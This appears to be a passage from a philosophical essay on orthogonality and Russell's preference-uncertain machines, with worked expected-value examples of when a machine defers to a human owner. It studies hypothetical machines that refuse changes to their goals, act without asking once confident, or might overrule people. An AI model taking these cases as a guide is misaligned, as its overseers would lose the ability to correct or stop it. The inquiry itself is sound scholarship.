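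Armstrong argues that intelligent reasoners don't have to converge on the same goals. If they did, a builder with an unusual goal could never give it to a superintelligent machine, even if she knew about the convergence and did everything she could to prevent it. He also imagines an oracle, a superintelligent machine that only answers questions about the world, connected to a much simpler machine whose goal is to make paperclips. The simple machine would ask the oracle what would follow from each possible action, then choose the action that led to the most paperclips. The combined system would pursue paperclips with superhuman skill. Even if the oracle knew every moral truth, the simple machine would never ask about them.

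Land would presumably deny that anyone could build such an oracle, since he thinks a mind has to want intelligence to become intelligent. Armstrong finds it counterintuitive that only machines with particular goals could have a general ability to predict, and he seems right that it is up to Land to explain why. But Armstrong's argument concerns which machines could exist. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* criticizes writers for moving from this claim about what is possible to the much stronger claim that we should expect almost no relationship between intelligence and motives.

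### Uncertainty about what people want

In 2019 the computer scientist Stuart Russell proposed a way to make machines cautious about their goals. The machine's only aim is to satisfy human preferences, but it starts out uncertain what those preferences are and learns about them from what people do. As Dung notes, ordinary reinforcement learning doesn't work this way. Russell's machine seems humble and defers to people, so one might conclude that humility gives a machine better goals.

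Suppose such a machine could drain a marsh to build houses. It thinks the owner is equally likely to value this at 40 or at −60. If it goes ahead, the expected value is ½ × 40 − ½ × 60 = −10. If it does nothing, the value is 0. If it lets her decide, and she knows what she wants, she will approve the plan when it is worth 40 and stop it otherwise, so the expected value is 20. The machine therefore lets her decide. This is an instance of Good's theorem, with the owner's decision as the free evidence.

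A paperclip maker could have the same amount of uncertainty about a different question. Draining the marsh will either gain 40 clips or lose 60, depending on the soil. This maker is just as aware of its ignorance, and it will defer to a geologist. But it can learn nothing about the soil from the owner's objections, so it has no reason to let her stop the work. If humility means attending to one's limitations and owning them, it is as humble as Russell's machine. Only Russell's machine defers to the owner, though, because her decision gives it information about what it is uncertain of.

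The machine's deference also weakens as it learns. Suppose it becomes 95% sure that she would value the houses at 40, and it knows that she mistakenly rejects one good plan in ten but never approves a bad one. Going ahead is worth 0.95 × 40 − 0.05 × 60 = 35, while letting her decide is worth 0.95 × 0.9 × 40 = 34.2, so the machine will drain the marsh without asking. This isn't a failure of humility, because the machine has good reasons for its greater confidence.

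Russell's machine never questions its final goal of satisfying human preferences. It holds that goal as firmly as the paperclip maker holds its own, and it would refuse a pill that changed what it wanted. A machine that was uncertain about its final goal would be more like the reasoner in the argument from open-mindedness, because it would want to do whatever is truly worth doing without yet knowing what that is. It would defer to whoever it thought was a good judge of that question, and it might not think people were. Dale and Saad say that, given humanity's moral track record, aligning AI with human preferences could as easily cause a catastrophe as prevent one. A machine that agreed with them might study our opinions carefully and then overrule us.
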